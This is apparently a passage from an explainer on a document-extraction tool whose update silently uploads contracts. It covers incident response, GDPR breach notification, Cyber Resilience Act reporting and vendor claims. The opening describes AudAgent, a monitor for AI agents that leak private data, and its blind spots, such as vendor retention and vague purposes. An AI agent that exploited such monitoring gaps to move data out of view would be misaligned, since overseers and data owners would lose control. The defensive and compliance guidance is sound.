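AudAgent could detect a document going to a hosted extractor, but it can't measure how long the vendor stores it, because it estimates retention from how long the data keeps reappearing in the agent's own run. Zheng and colleagues found purposes such as "to provide and improve our services" too vague to check in detail, so AudAgent tests only whether the data is relevant to the task. In RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents*, Zheng asks companies to describe more specifically how they collect, process and share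 data.

AudAgent would be more useful against a tool whose description draws out the conversation, since the private data then appears in the call itself.

### What to do when a leak appears

Version 2.4 reaches the team's machines on a Monday morning, and nobody notices the monitor's alert until noon on Wednesday of the following week. By then the extractor has processed 1,500 contracts, and it processes another 25 every working hour. The team should take these steps in order.

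1. **Cut the tool's network access.** The team disconnects the extractor but does not uninstall it, since that would destroy evidence. It also blocks the upload address on the company's firewall. The block protects other machines that run the same release, and the firewall's record of refused connections will show where they are. If the extractor ran under a lawyer's account without a sandbox, the whole machine should come off the network, because the code could have stolen passwords or installed something else.

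2. **Preserve the installed version and the logs.** The team copies the package, its libraries, the harness log, the network records and the configuration to storage that the affected machine can't change, and writes down the hash of each file. Speed matters here because an automatic update could replace version 2.4, the publisher could delete it from the registry, and many systems overwrite their logs after a few weeks. The team can then run the test for the cause on a copy.

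3. **List the exposed documents.** The harness log gives the path of every file passed to `extract_text` since version 2.4 first ran. If the log doesn't record versions, the team can use the date on the installed files, or failing that the date of the release.

4. **Change any secrets the documents contained.** Contracts and their schedules can include portal passwords, access keys and door codes. The team should cancel the old ones as well as issue new ones, working from a clean machine, and check whether anyone used them in the meantime. Nobody can quickly replace a bank account number, so the team should warn the account's owner about fraudulent payment requests.

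5. **Notify the publisher and the registry.** The registry needs the exact version and hash so that it can remove the release. The publisher should state in writing which files it received, who else has them and when it will delete them. If the publisher looks malicious, the team should contact the registry first, because a warning gives a thief time to remove evidence.

6. **Look for other installations.** The team searches for the package's hash on other laptops, in shared container images and in automated jobs. It also searches old network records for the upload address, which can reveal a copy installed under another name. Laptops used at home may never appear in the firewall's records and need a separate check.

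The Isle of Man centre's playbook puts changing credentials before reviewing logs. That order makes sense when a tool steals credentials, and a team with enough people can do both at once. But copying the logs usually takes only a few minutes and shouldn't wait until the credentials have been changed.

The team should check the list from step 3 against the network records. The 1,500 contracts total about 2.25 GB. If the extractor sent roughly that much, it probably uploaded all of them once. If it sent 5 GB, it may also have taken files that no call mentions, and the team has to consider everything the account could read. If it sent only 225 MB, it may have uploaded a tenth of the contracts or just the text of all of them. Unless the team can match uploads to particular calls, it should treat all 1,500 as exposed.

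For a hosted extractor, the team cancels its access key instead of cutting a connection. The team has no code to preserve, but it should save the terms in force at the time, emails from the operator and any list of stored files the operator provides.

### Processor duties and breach notification under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies to the personal data in the contracts, such as names, signatures and contact details. It usually doesn't cover a contract's prices or trade secrets, although confidentiality terms may protect them. The company is the controller, which means it decides why and how to use the personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

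Article 28 requires a controller to choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees and to have a binding contract with each. The processor may act only on documented instructions, may not bring in another processor without authorisation, and must delete or return the data when the service ends.

The publisher of an offline extractor isn't a processor because it receives no data, so version 2.3 needs no Article 28 contract. Version 2.4 sends the publisher personal data that it uses for its own purpose, which normally makes it a controller for those copies. The publisher would then need its own legal basis for holding them, and "to improve OCR" is unlikely to be enough when nobody told the people named in the copied contracts about this use.

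A hosted OCR service is usually a processor. If it trains on the pages without instructions to do so, it counts as a controller for that use under Article 28(10). If the company accepted a "service improvement" clause, it also has to justify giving the vendor the data for that purpose.

Article 33 covers personal data breaches, which include unauthorised disclosure resulting from a breach of security. The silent upload in version 2.4 fits this description even if the publisher meant no harm. An upload is harder to classify if the publisher mentioned it in terms that the company accepted without reading. The company then arguably authorised the disclosure, and its main problem might be an unlawful transfer instead of a breach.

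Under the GDPR, the controller has to notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It may send the details in stages, and it has to keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report. A processor has to tell the controller without undue delay. If the risk to people is high, the controller generally has to tell them too (Article 34).

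Official guidance treats a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If the contracts team reaches that point at noon on Wednesday, the 72 hours end at noon on Saturday, so the team can't delay the notice until Monday to finish counting documents.

### The proposed 96-hour deadline

A proposed change to this deadline isn't yet in force. According to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the deadline to 96 hours and to require notice only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. That position keeps the 96 hours and the higher threshold, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains, and would have each country set up a single entry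 point for incident reports. Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has adopted its own position, which it had not done when Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) appeared on 24 November.

For the contracts team, the extra day would move the deadline to noon on Sunday. The higher threshold could matter more, because the company might no longer have to notify anyone if a careless publisher had received only names and office telephone numbers and could prove that it had deleted them. If a criminal had obtained identity documents, the company would almost certainly still have to give notice.

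### Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places duties on manufacturers of software and hardware. The extractor's publisher is the manufacturer, and a company that only uses the tool has no reporting duty under the Act.

The Act covers software supplied commercially in the EU, whether paid or free. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026), this includes software that runs on the user's own system, but not necessarily software that runs remotely. The Act therefore covers a local extractor more clearly than a hosted one. It may not cover a volunteer's free package at all, and its reporting rules won't apply to open-source stewards, the organisations that support such projects, until December 2027.

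The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product and any severe incident affecting the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or about a month after the full notification for a severe incident. The manufacturer files through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users.

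Whether version 2.4 triggers this duty depends on how the upload got into it. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives an attacker's compromise of the manufacturer's release channel as an example of a severe incident. A thief who published version 2.4 from the publisher's account would fit that example.

An upload that the publisher added on purpose is harder to classify. It weakens the product's protection of confidential data, which is part of the definition of a severe incident. But the publisher could argue that a planned feature isn't an incident, and no attacker has exploited a flaw. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard suggests considering a voluntary report when the classification is uncertain. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), ENISA's platform didn't accept voluntary reports at launch. For now,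 a publisher would probably have to contact its national response team directly.

The contracts team's message to the publisher can start the 24-hour reporting period. Under the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment makes it reasonably certain that a reportable event has occurred, and a customer's report can lead to that assessment. The team should send the hash, the upload address and the times of the connections, and keep proof of the date it sent them. It can also take its evidence to the national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act.

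### Contract claims against the vendor

The company may have a claim if the publisher promised that the extractor worked offline, agreed to keep documents confidential, or signed a data processing agreement. The network record and the preserved copy of version 2.4 would be the main evidence.

A paid licence often limits the publisher's liability to the fees of the past year. If the extractor costs €40 a month, the limit is €480. Checking 1,500 contracts at ten minutes each takes 250 hours, which would cost €15,000 at €60 an hour, not counting any claims from the other companies that signed them. Free software usually comes "as is", with no promises to enforce. In many legal systems, such limits don't protect a publisher that caused the harm deliberately.

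People whose data leaked can also claim compensation from the company as well as the publisher under Article 82 of the GDPR. The company's defence would depend partly on whether it had taken reasonable security measures, such as the sandbox and the review of updates.

| | Careless publisher | Publisher whose account was stolen | Malicious publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the copies | A known company that can confirm deletion | The thief | The publisher, perhaps under a false name |
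| The company's notice under Article 33 | Due unless risk is unlikely | Almost certainly due | Almost certainly due |
| Report under the Cyber Resilience Act | Uncertain | Due from the publisher as a severe incident | Unlikely to arrive, so the team should alert the authorities itself |
| Contract claim | Practical, but often capped | Depends on how well the publisher protected its account | Strong on paper, hard to collect |

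When the 72 hours run out, the company often won't know which column applies. It can file a first notice that describes the upload and the number of contracts, then add the publisher's explanation when it arrives.
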